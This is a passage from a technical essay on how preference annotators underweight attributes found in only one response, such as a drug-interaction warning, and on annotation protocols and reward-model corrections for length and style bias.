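| No warning in either response | 31% | −0.8 |
| Warning in B, no line in A | 45% | −0.2 |
| Warning in B, "none given" in A | 67% | +0.7 |

The warning adds 0.6 without a counterpart and 1.5 with one, so the estimate of λ is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. With 370 independent judgments for each of the two baselines and each of the two pairs with a warning, the standard error would be about 0.11 and the 95% interval roughly 0.2 to 0.6. The estimate is useful only if annotators care about the warning. If the warning's full value were 0.3, the standard error would be about 0.56, and we would learn almost nothing about λ.

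A logistic regression can estimate these weights from all the pairs at once. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses one to learn how much 12 features of chatbot answers matter to users. Its regression includes a penalty that shrinks the weights, which helps with prediction. To estimate λ, researchers should leave the penalty out, because it could shrink the two weights by different amounts.

Headings might also make choices more consistent, which would raise every weight and make λ look too small. Dividing the warning's weight by the weight of length in the same version corrects for this, because length always has a counterpart. But the correction can mislead if annotators use length to judge completeness. Suppose the line in A leads them to halve the weight of length, from 0.4 to 0.2 per 100 words, while the warning stays at 0.6. The corrected estimate would be (0.6/0.4)/(0.6/0.2) =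 0.5, although the warning's weight never changed. Researchers should report the separate weights as well as the ratio.

The same ratio can be calculated for people who rate each response alone. Researchers can compare every rating of A with every rating of B for the same prompt and count how often B's is higher, treating a tie as half a win. Noisier ratings shrink both weights by a similar factor, so the ratio changes little. The alignability account predicts a ratio near 1 for this group and a lower one for people who judge responses side by side. Omission neglect predicts a ratio below 1 for both groups.

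### How many judgments the test needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in B's win rate from 55% to 65% when A gets its line. For an 80% chance of finding the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgments in each version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.475}{0.01} \approx 370$$

This assumes that every judgment comes from a different person. If each annotator judges $m$ pairs, and one annotator's judgments have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of judgments needed grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 10 pairs each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each version needs about 700 judgments from 70 people. Showing every version to the same annotators would cancel out some personal differences, but anyone who has seen a "Safety notes" line may start looking for warnings in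 later pairs.

Testing the central prediction takes more data, because researchers must show that the line has a larger effect in side-by-side judging than in separate judging. If the win rate rises by 10 points in side-by-side judging and stays at 55% in separate judging, they need about 760 judgments in each of the four groups, or roughly 3,000 in total. The separate-judging groups would need even more, since each comparison there requires two ratings.

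Annotators also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged 75 pairs of answers to their own questions and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68% of pairs. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If each label has the same chance $e$ of being flipped at random, then two labels agree with probability

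$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.68$$

which gives $e = 0.2$. So about one label in five would differ from the person's settled preference. This may be slightly too high, because a tie on the second occasion counted as a change, and with only ten people the estimate is rough.

Flips at this rate correspond to an $\eta$ of 0.6 in Cai and Li's formula. If the win rates under people's settled preferences were 55% and 65%, the observed rates would be 53% and 59%, and each version would need about 1,070 judgments instead of 370. Win rates from a pilot study already include this noise, so researchers should use them to calculate the sample size.

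Other data also show a lot of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to pairs of very similar items on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms. Wu's participants agreed with the labels in an existing Anthropic dataset only 56.1% of the time. By contrast, in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people gave stable answers when they rated the similarity of the same two responses twice, with the order reversed. Annotators may perceive differences quite consistently but vary in how they weigh them.

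Average preferences can be reliable even when individual preference judgments aren't. *LLMAdBench* repeatedly split its data into random halves and found that the reliability of the overall preferences was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it. An experiment that compares averages is therefore feasible.

Label noise can also make a reward model favour long answers. When Wu flipped training labels at random, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped, which left the labels with no information. A reward model that favours long answers is therefore weak evidence that annotators do, and researchers should estimate λ from the annotators' own choices.

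## Changing the annotation task

Developers can't tell from labels alone how much weight an annotator gave the warfarin warning, so they may do better to change what the annotator does before choosing. The change doesn't have to remove the whole discount. In the painkiller example, A's extra length is worth 0.8 and B's warning is worth 1.5, so most annotators will choose B once the retained weight λ exceeds 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53. No published study appears to have measured λ under a modified protocol. The evidence comes instead from product experiments, AI judges and developers who adopted a protocol for other reasons.

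### Rating before choosing

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes how the company's annotators compare two models. They see both responses, score each from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect), label common failures if they wish, and only then choose between them. Annotators therefore have to judge each response on its own merits before weighing one against the other. Someone who has given one response a 5 and the other a 4 has a reason to reconsider before choosing the lower-scored one.

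Cohere doesn't report whether these choices differ from plain ones. Both responses stay on the screen, so some of the bias may remain, as it seemed to in Kivetz and Simonson's rating test. A stricter version would hide the second response until the annotator had scored the first, much as PREPAIR does for AI judges.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, used a similar order with 29 professional annotators of Chinese responses. The annotators scored each response against written criteria, directly compared only those with equal scores, and then checked the final ranking against the scores. In the two halves of the resulting test set, the chosen responses were 4% and 2% shorter than the rejected ones. GPT-4o labelled a separate training set by comparing pairs directly, and there the chosen responses were 16% longer. We would expect this difference if scoring first reduces the influence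 of length. But one set was labelled by people and the other by a model, and the people could also look facts up, so the order of the steps may explain little of the difference.

Ties are a weakness of both protocols, and the bias would matter most in tied pairs. On a five-point scale, the two ibuprofen responses could easily get the same score. Wen and colleagues had annotators settle ties by comparing the responses directly, which brings back the original problem for pairs that are close in quality. Cohere leaves ties out when it turns ratings into training pairs, so the reward model learns nothing from them.

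Another step in Cohere's data collection might help more than the ratings. If the two scores differ and the better response scores below the maximum, the annotator improves it, and Cohere adds the rewritten version to the preference data. An annotator who preferred A but had read the warning in B could copy the warning into A. The new A would count as better than the old one, and the reward model would learn from a pair that is nearly identical except for the warning. This works only if the annotator thinks the warning is worth copying, and rewriting takes longer than choosing.

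Careful scoring is slow too. The annotators in *CHEEMS* completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes.

### Listing the differences

Annotators could also write down how the responses differ before they choose. This should keep them from overlooking content that appears in only one response. But a general request might produce a list about length, layout and tone, since Gentner and Markman's student participants listed mostly alignable differences. It would be safer to ask what each response contains that the other lacks.

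The list also has to come before the choice, because people may otherwise justify whatever they think they chose, as Wu's participants did.

The available test used only AI annotators. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B score responses to the same prompts in six ways. They then trained a smaller model on each set of labels using direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference labels without a separate reward model. The table gives each trained model's average over five benchmarks, out of 100.

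| What the AI annotator did | Average |
|---|---|
| Scored each response alone | 43.45 |
| Scored two responses together | 41.47 |
| Listed pros and cons, then scored both | 41.75 |
| Followed a short scoring guide | 41.30 |
| Followed the guide and listed pros and cons | 41.23 |
| Answered yes-or-no questions, then scored both | 40.33 |

The smaller model averaged 34.03 before this training, so every set of labels helped. Listing pros and cons added only 0.28 points to plain scoring of the pair, and nothing when the annotator also had a guide. Hiding the other response made a difference of about two points. He and colleagues suggest that seeing two responses at once overloads the judge, which is a different explanation from alignability.

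These averages measure the trained model, not whether the labels were right, and AI judges grade three of the five benchmarks. The prompt also called for the merits of both responses in general. Having human annotators name the content found in only one response is a more specific task and could work better. It would add perhaps a minute or two to each pair.

### Marking passages and reading critiques

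In fine-grained feedback, annotators highlight passages and say what is right or wrong with them, which changes how they read. An annotator who has to mark up all of Response B will probably notice a warning in its last sentence, whereas the reading studies suggest that one who only has to choose a response may stop reading early.

The method works better for errors than for omissions, because annotators can't highlight the warning that is missing from Response A. If they mark only errors, neither ibuprofen response gets any marks. They would have to mark strengths too, and a 350-word response has more sentences to mark than a 150-word one. They would also disagree about some of the marks, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did about factual errors. Cohere's failure labels are a version of the same idea that takes less work, but they are optional, so an annotator in a hurry can skip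 them.

A language model could do some of this work by writing a critique of each response for the annotator to read. An annotator who has never heard of warfarin could judge the value of the warning much more easily if the critique included a sentence on why the combination is dangerous. That sentence would cost little to generate and might save the annotator a search.

But AI critics may miss what a response leaves out. Fox and colleagues' AI judges were often little better than chance at spotting a missing fact in a clinical note. A critique of A might therefore praise its clear layout and never mention drug interactions. A critique that ends in a verdict could also underweight a flaw it describes accurately, as Jeong and colleagues' judges did, and pass that mistake on to the annotator. It would be better for the model to explain and check claims and leave the choice to the annotator.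 Both findings concern AI judges working alone, not people reading critiques. An experiment with the "Safety notes" pairs could measure how critiques change λ in the people who read them.

### Asking whether something is missing

A presence check makes an attribute that appears in only one response alignable. For each response, the annotator answers a question such as "Does it warn about dangerous drug interactions?" The answer is yes for B and no for A, so B's warning now has a counterpart in the "no" for A.

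Sanbonmatsu and colleagues tested something close to this. In their third experiment, 98 business students read three good points about a car, then divided 100% of importance among the attributes on a list. One group's list had nine attributes, including the three in the description, while the other group's had only those three. Both lists ended with a line for "all other attributes".

Students given the complete list assigned 34.7% of the importance to the three described attributes, compared with 80.8% among students given the short list. They also rated the car lower, at 0.31 rather than 1.65 on a scale from −4 to 4. Naming the missing attributes made people think less of a description that omitted them. In annotation, a question about drug interactions might similarly make A look less thorough. However, the students saw only one car, so the experiment didn't test whether the list would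 have changed a choice between two.

A presence check could also push the weight too high. *The Mere Search Effect* (Kim and Hedgcock, 2025) found that consumers who have to search for a missing attribute rely on it more once they find it. An annotator who looks for a warning in A, fails to find one and then finds it in B has done much the same. If this raised λ to 1.5, the warning would count for 2.25, and a response without it would need about 560 extra words to make up for it instead of 375. Some developers might accept that error for a drug warning, but it would be a mistake to give that much weight to a reminder to drink water.

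Developers might instead try a general instruction, such as asking annotators to picture a particular person who is about to take the tablets. In *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014) found that people notice missing information more when they think concretely, but this applied to secondary features as well as primary ones. Concrete thinking may also have a drawback, since Malkoc, Zauberman and Ulu found that abstract thinking helps people use unique attributes. The same instruction could make an annotator notice that A lacks a warning but also rely more on length.

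A reference answer can reveal an omission without any questions. In a human check in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in a technical subject saw a correct answer next to the two responses. They were told to prioritize correctness and to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the responses were otherwise tied. They could also call a tie or reject both responses.

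This rule would keep length from outweighing a factual error, but it could fail in the painkiller case. Everything in Response A is true, so if "correct" means free of false statements, A and B tie, and the label then depends on length and layout. To prevent this, the instructions would have to count a serious omission as an error, and the reference answer would have to include the warning.

### Giving unlike things the same label

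*Consumer decision making and variety of offerings* (Herrmann, Heitmann and colleagues, 2009) reports two experiments with a virtual car configurator, a program in which customers choose the features of a car. How customers handled a wider choice of versions depended mainly on whether the attributes were alignable. Relabelling the options was enough to make them seem alignable, an effect the researchers call "pseudoalignability". For example, a seller might describe both a sunroof and heated seats as a "comfort package".

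An annotation form could do the same with headings such as "safety" and "practical advice". This might lead annotators to give the warning more weight, but a broad label can also hide it. Both ibuprofen responses advise taking the tablets with food, which an annotator could reasonably count as safety advice. Both would then pass on "safety", and the form would record a commonality instead of the difference that matters. "Names a dangerous drug interaction" is a better label because only B meets it.

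Even a precise label may shift the bias to attributes that have no label. Suppose one response warns about warfarin and another of equal length says to seek urgent care if the legs go numb. Annotators value each warning at 1.5. With no labels and λ at 0.4, each warning counts for 0.6, and the responses split the votes evenly. Now suppose the form has a line for drug interactions, which restores the first warning to its full weight, but no line for urgent symptoms. The log-odds of choosing the first response become 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, so it wins 71% of the time, although the two responses are equally good.

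With the form, a point loses weight if the form's designer didn't name it, rather than if the other response had nothing like it. That may still be an improvement, because developers can read and correct the form, and its labels stay the same from pair to pair. In the earlier example of X, Y and Z, a line that always gave caveat strength full weight would remove the circular preference, because X would beat Y by 0.3, Y would beat Z by 0.7 and X would beat Z by 1.0.

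### What the checklist's author didn't foresee

The main objection to checklists is that the author has to guess what will matter, and annotators may neglect everything else. Adding a final line for "anything else" is unlikely to solve the problem. In the car experiment, students with the complete list assigned 65.3% of the importance to attributes outside the description. Students with the short list should have given about the same share to "all other attributes", but they gave it 19.2%.

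Sanbonmatsu and colleagues modelled their test on a 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, who asked people how often various problems stop a car from starting. When the researchers removed three of the six named problems, people raised their estimates for the three that remained instead of counting the removed problems under "all other problems".

A checklist can also turn a judgment into a count. Suppose a form asks whether each response answers the question about ibuprofen, gives the dose, explains how to take the tablets and is easy to scan. Response A gets four out of four, and B, a plain paragraph, gets three. Adding a question about drug interactions, which only B mentions, brings them level at four out of five, so B's warning counts no more than A's headings. Kivetz and Simonson's respondents seem to have counted in this way once the researchers filled in the missing values.

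The lowest score in the *AIR* table came from a checklist of this kind. A small language model read the user's request and wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response fulfilled it. The AI annotator answered them for both responses and had to base its scores partly on the number of yeses. The trained model averaged 0.9 points lower than with the short guide and a list of pros and cons. He and colleagues suspect that the questions narrowed what the annotator considered. Since the questions came from the request alone, a user who asked about back pain without mentioning warfarin would probably not have got a question about the drug.

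A person with medical training would write better questions than a small model did, but expertise doesn't remove the problem entirely. Legal experts wrote the rubrics in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, and those rubrics still missed most of the differences in quality.

The objection is weaker when the purpose is to compare two particular responses. A point that neither response makes can't favour either of them, so the list only has to cover what at least one of them contains. A developer could build it from the responses themselves, in roughly this way:

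1. A program or a person splits both responses into separate claims and merges the duplicates.
2. The annotator sees the claims in random order, without knowing which response made them, and rates how much each would matter to the user.
3. The annotator then sees the two responses, with a note of which claims each contains.
4. The annotator makes an open choice, with no total to follow, and can also reject both responses.

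The warfarin warning would be on this list because B contains it. The ratings would reduce the advantage a long response gets from making many small points, and the open choice would let annotators consider qualities such as tone that don't break down into claims. The option to reject both is for dangers that neither response mentions.

The second step has some support from Kivetz and Simonson, who found somewhat less of the effect when people rated the attributes first. They suggest that rating first leads people to clarify what they want and commit to it. The timing matters, because another 150 respondents rated importance after choosing, and their ratings reflected the choice they had just made. On a scale from 0 to 10, computer attributes scored 7.8 when both options had a value for them and 7.0 when only one did. For yogurt, the scores were 7.1 and 5.9. An annotator who rates the warning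 after choosing A may therefore just be justifying the choice.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on annotators. The rubric study replaced the open choice with scores, and *AIR* based the scores on the number of yes answers, so neither shows what happens when people go through a checklist and then choose freely. The main drawback is the time it takes. If two responses contained 15 claims between them, an annotator would have to make 15 ratings before starting to compare the responses.

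### Choosing different pairs

Developers can also change which responses annotators see, without changing the instructions. If both responses address the same risk, their warnings are alignable, so the annotator can compare them directly. For example, response A might say "check with your doctor about other medicines" while response B names warfarin and bleeding. The difference should then get more weight, as with Slovic and MacPhillamy's test scores.

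Such pairs may be scarce. If 20% of a model's responses contain a warning, both responses in a random pair will have one only 4% of the time. Generating more responses is easy, so the larger problem is that these pairs only train a reward model to prefer a specific warning to a vague one. The model would have to generalize from them to prefer a vague warning to none.

Matching the responses for length would remove the main difference that competes with the warning for annotators' preference. If the responses differed only in the warning, and it was worth 1.5 at λ = 0.4, annotators would choose the response with the warning 65% of the time. Most labels would then favor the right response, but the reward model would still learn a weight of 0.6 for the warning instead of 1.5, so it could still rank a much longer response without the warning too high.

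A more expensive approach starts with the distinction annotators should learn to reward. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to answer in line with Islamic ethical and legal traditions. Their experts sometimes chose a distinction first, such as the one between scholarly consensus and legitimate disagreement, then wrote questions to test whether models respected it. They labelled each response great, acceptable or unacceptable, and later paired the unacceptable responses with answers an expert had written or revised. A reviewer with a list of dangerous drug combinations could build pairs about medicines the same way.

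In these pairs, the preference comes from a judgment against a standard rather than a choice between the two texts, so there is less room for a discount. However, the experts saw three responses at once, and the researchers had dropped further models because reading so many long answers was too burdensome. With this method, experts also find only the failures they think to look for, which is the checklist problem at an earlier stage.

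### Experts, time and pay

Experts already have something like a mental checklist. In another experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, 171 students read four comments about a bicycle and then listed the attributes that matter most in any bicycle. The researchers counted how many of the listed attributes appeared in those comments and how many appeared in four other comments the students hadn't seen.

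| Knowledge of bicycles | Students | From the comments they read | From the other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 91 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| Moderate | 62 | 2.18 | 1.42 |
| High | 18 | 2.22 | 1.78 |

Only the most knowledgeable students showed no significant preference for what they had just read, but there were only 18 of them, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference. This suggests having pharmacists annotate prompts about medicines, since they are more likely to notice what an answer leaves out.

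Expert time is expensive, however. Sencar and colleagues needed seven experts for about a year to produce some 2,800 example answers and 5,400 preference pairs. In a blind test on 150 new prompts, experts preferred the model trained on the answers in 51.3% of judgments and the original model in 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs brought a much smaller improvement (28.0% against 20.9%) that was not statistically significant. The pairs were added second, when there was less left to improve, so the comparison slightly favors the answers. Still, a developer with a pharmacist for a week might gain more by asking for good answers that contain the right warnings than by asking which of two existing answers is better.

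Extra time would mainly help annotators who skip the warning or need to check whether it is true. Pay alone looks even less promising, since rewards failed in the 1974 study, though Kivetz and Simonson leave open whether incentives could make people who dislike effortful thinking behave like those who enjoy it.

Developers sometimes clean their data by keeping only the most emphatic labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this because those labels were more consistent. But if confident choices are more prone to the bias, as the product studies suggest, this filter would remove noise while increasing the share of biased labels.

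## Correcting the reward model

Developers can't relabel every dataset they own, so some correct the reward model or the data it learns from. They can lower the weight on length and layout, or raise the weight on qualities that only one response has. In the painkiller example, the biased reward model gives length the same weight as annotators do, 0.4 per 100 words, but gives the warfarin warning 0.6 when annotators value it at 1.5. The best-developed methods change the weight on length, although the error is in the weight on the warning.

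### Subtracting the effect of length

The simplest correction is a regression with an extra term for length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) applies one to AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. The judge's verdicts depended heavily on length. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

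Dubois and colleagues modelled the chance that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\big(\Delta \ell / s\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

The $\theta$ terms are the strengths of the two models, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ is the weight on length. The tanh function levels off, so a very long answer gains little from becoming longer. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. After fitting the model, the researchers set $\Delta\ell$ to zero and averaged the predictions over all instructions to estimate how often $m$ would win if both models wrote answers of the same length.

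With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07).

The method can wrongly attribute the effect of poor quality to length. Someone could exploit this by cutting a model's weak answers down to a few characters, so that their losses are attributed to shortness. When the researchers did this to answers from GPT-4, the plain win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. Penalizing large values of $\phi$ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

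Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, made a similar correction to human votes in 2024. They fitted

$$\min_{\beta,\gamma} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{BCE}\Big(\sigma\big(X_i^{\top}\beta + Z_i^{\top}\gamma\big),\, Y_i\Big)$$

For vote $i$, $X_i$ records which two models competed, and $Y_i$ records which one won. The vector $Z_i$ holds the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. BCE is the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes. The fit gives each model a strength in $\beta$ and each style feature a weight in $\gamma$. Li and colleagues divided each difference in length by the combined length of the two answers. The result would be 200/500, or 0.4, for the ibuprofen responses, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 words.

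Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. With style controlled, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Both corrections are still in use. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site's Bradley–Terry ranking includes extra features for style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more terms from May 2026, after the site began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured the response on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Researchers still report length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates when testing new ways to correct reward models.

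These regressions correct rankings of models, but a developer could also correct a reward model by estimating how many points it gives per 100 words and subtracting that amount for every 100 words in a response. Dubois and colleagues suggest trying their method in RLHF. *Preference learning in shades of gray* instead gave its reward models length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt as extra inputs, which helped them fit the human labels, including any bias in those labels. Their scores for predicting the labels rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

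The size of the length effect is hard to estimate from existing votes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may go with real quality, since step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the best length depends on the task, and that a summary should be more concise than creative writing. A single length effect for all prompts would be wrong for at least one of these tasks. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also warn about datasets in which people judge answers to their own prompts, as Arena's voters do. Medical experts may ask specialised questions, receive long technical answers and prefer them for professional reasons. A regression that doesn't account for who is voting would count part of that preference as an effect of length.

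### Rewriting the losing response

Developers can also add training examples that teach the reward model not to reward a particular feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with counterfactual data augmentation, separately for each of the five features they had tested. For jargon, the procedure was roughly this:

1. Label every response in the Skywork training data as having jargon or not.
2. Select the pairs in which neither response has it.
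3. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response with more jargon.
4. Add a new pair in which the original chosen response beats the rewritten one.
5. Mix in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, so that the new data doesn't shift the reward model too far, and train it further on the result.

The researchers measured miscalibration, the share of test pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the human majority. Averaged over the five features, it fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

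Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, for which miscalibration fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the original reward models favoured structured answers about as often as people did and sycophantic ones less often.

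The procedure makes overcorrection likely. The rewritten response had already lost before GPT-4o added jargon to it, and no annotator judged the new pair, so the new label would be the same whether people hated jargon or slightly liked it. The size of the correction therefore depends on how many pairs the developer adds, and someone has to check the result against human judgments. Those judgments may also be biased if people saw both responses.

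### Removing a direction from the network

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Their method, mechanistic reward shaping, changes the model's internal activations, the list of numbers $h$ from which the final layer computes the score. To find the part of $h$ that represents length, they collect activations for wordy and concise versions of the same correct answers. They subtract the average of one group from the average of the other and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction $p$. The corrected activations are

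$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, nothing that lies along the direction $p$ can affect the score any more.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. An older model ranked the correct answer above a wrong one 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was concise, no better than guessing, and 83.7% of the time when it was wordy. Newer models had the opposite problem. One from the Allen Institute for AI ranked the correct answer higher 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was wordy. Its developers had curated its training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create a bias toward short ones.

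The correction raised the Allen Institute model's score on wordy answers to 75.5% and left its score on concise ones almost unchanged. The older model fell to about 46% on both, so removing its preference for length didn't enable it to recognise correct mathematics.

The reward models also penalised uncertainty. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy at choosing it over an unhedged wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the older model to 30.6 for a small new one. As with human labels, giving less weight to unique attributes can't produce such a penalty. Nor does a penalty on hedges show how these models treat a definite warning.

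Removing the uncertainty direction nearly eliminated the penalty, leaving differences between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The models still tended to prefer the direct version when they could recognise the correct answer, and mostly preferred the hedged version when they couldn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test, stayed at 70.1% with this correction and fell to 69.3% with the length correction. The researchers could statistically rule out only a loss of five points or more, about the gap between the top five models on that leaderboard.

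The length correction also helped when reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new prompts, improving the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate for four of the five models.

This method would do harm if developers used it to remove a direction for drug warnings, because the warfarin warning's weight would fall from 0.6 to zero. In principle, they could strengthen the direction instead. If the final layer computes a weighted sum, the formula multiplies the warning's contribution by $1 - \alpha$, so $\alpha = -1.5$ would raise the weight from 0.6 to 1.5. But developers would need to know $\lambda$ to choose that value, which equals $1 - 1/\lambda$. Fein and colleagues used only positive values of $\alpha$.

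The method failed for sycophancy, where Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Drug warnings may also lack a single direction, because a warning's value depends on the question and on whether the warning is true.

### Why the warning stays underweighted

Suppose a developer removes the length effect perfectly. The table compares three responses that lack the warfarin warning with Response B, which has it. A positive number means the response without the warning scores higher.

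| Response without the warning | Annotators' values | Biased reward model | Length removed | Shared dimensions at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words longer | −0.7 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| 500 words longer | +0.5 | +1.4 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Same length, clearer (worth 1.0) | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

Removing length from the reward ranks the painkiller pair (first row) correctly. But the warning still counts for only 0.6, and a response with a reminder to drink water, which is worth 0.1, would now also beat one with 200 extra words.

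In the second row, the longer response is better by the annotators' own values, perhaps because it covers more of what the user needs. Removing the effect of length also removes the credit for that content and reverses a correct ranking. In the third row, the responses are the same length, so the correction has no effect and the reward model still scores a clearer explanation above a more valuable warning.

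The correction in the last column would work in all three cases. A ranking depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so cutting the weight of every shared dimension to 40% has the same effect as raising the warning to its full value. Partial length control may therefore help more than full control. However, the right fraction is λ, and the developer would have to reduce clarity, tone and every other shared dimension to the same fraction. Regressions for length and layout do not adjust most of these dimensions.

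Adding a term for warnings to Arena's regression wouldn't solve the problem. The regression would estimate how much voters had rewarded warnings, which is 0.6 in this example. Developers need information from outside the labels to learn that the figure should be 1.5.

### Adding pairs with a known answer

One source of outside information is a pair of responses whose correct order the developer already knows. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, built such pairs automatically. Their method, Crome, treats some qualities, such as accuracy and relevance, as causes of a response's value, and everything else as merely correlated with it. It works as follows:

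1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter for a given question.
2. It rewrites a response to make one of those qualities better or worse and to change as little else as possible. The better version becomes the chosen response in a new pair.
3. The researchers attach pairs of responses to unrelated questions and label each pair a tie, since neither response answers the question.
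4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

For a tie, the loss is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, and it is lowest when the scores are equal. If a longer response is no more relevant to an unrelated question than a shorter one, the reward model learns not to reward the extra length. The researchers do not have to list the superficial features they want it to ignore.

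Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method for making reward models robust. These are the RewardBench accuracies for Bradley–Terry reward models built on Gemma 2 9B.

| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| Hard chat | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| Safety | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| Reasoning | 91.2 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
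| Average | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |

The large gain in safety is encouraging for warnings, though these tests mainly cover harmful requests. Crome did worse than RRM on hard chat questions, and again with another base model. Crome's results also depend on which language model lists the qualities. With the weaker Gemma 3 27B, a version of Crome that compares responses directly averaged 85.2% instead of 87.8%, still above RRM's 82.5%.

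Developers could use the same approach for caveats. A pharmacist would confirm that the warfarin warning is correct and important, and a program would delete it from Response B to create a second version. The developer would then label the original as better. No annotator compares the two versions, so nobody can discount the warning. The rest of the text should stay identical, because if the developer instead added a warning to a response that was already better, the reward model could learn to reward that response's other merits instead.

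Such pairs show the reward model which response is better, but not by how much. Suppose the model learns about warnings only from pairs whose responses are identical except that one includes a warning. In the original pairs, annotators choose the response with the warning 65% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 0.6. In the added pairs, the response with the warning is always the preferred one.

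| Added pairs as a share of the total | Fitted weight of the warning |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0.8 |
| 49% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 3.3 |

The developer, perhaps without realising it, sets the warning's weight by choosing how many pairs to add. A better option is to label each added pair with a probability. A weight of 1.5 corresponds to an 82% chance that the response with the warning wins. However, someone has to supply that figure, for example by asking experts how much the warning is worth compared with other improvements.

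A reward model trained this way may also learn to reward any sentence that looks like a warning. Crome's ties would help with the most obvious cases, because the ibuprofen responses would be labeled as tied when the question is about bicycle repair. They wouldn't teach the reward model to ignore a false or trivial warning in an answer about ibuprofen. To teach that, the pharmacist would also have to supply pairs in which the response without such a warning is better.

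### Estimating the discount from ratings

A developer who has both ratings of single responses and side-by-side choices can try to estimate λ and use it to correct the warning's weight. The two kinds of judgment have different scales, so the developer has to compare how people trade one quality against another in each dataset. Suppose regressions on the two datasets give these results.

| Data | 100 extra words | Warning | Words that equal one warning |
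|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side choices (log-odds) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 150 |
| Single ratings (rating points) | 0.1 | 0.375 | 375 |

If people who rate a response alone give the warning its full weight, λ is 150/375, or 0.4. Dividing the warning's weight in the choices, 0.6, by λ gives 1.5.

The calculation assumes that the format affects only how much weight raters give the warning. Hsee's experiments suggest that length may also count for less when people see only one response. If length had half as much influence on ratings, a warning would appear to be worth 750 words. The estimate of λ would fall to 0.2, and the corrected weight would be 3.0, twice the right value. If the raters instead didn't understand the danger and gave the warning half the weight it deserved, the estimate of λ would be 0.8 and the corrected weight would be 0.75, half the right value.

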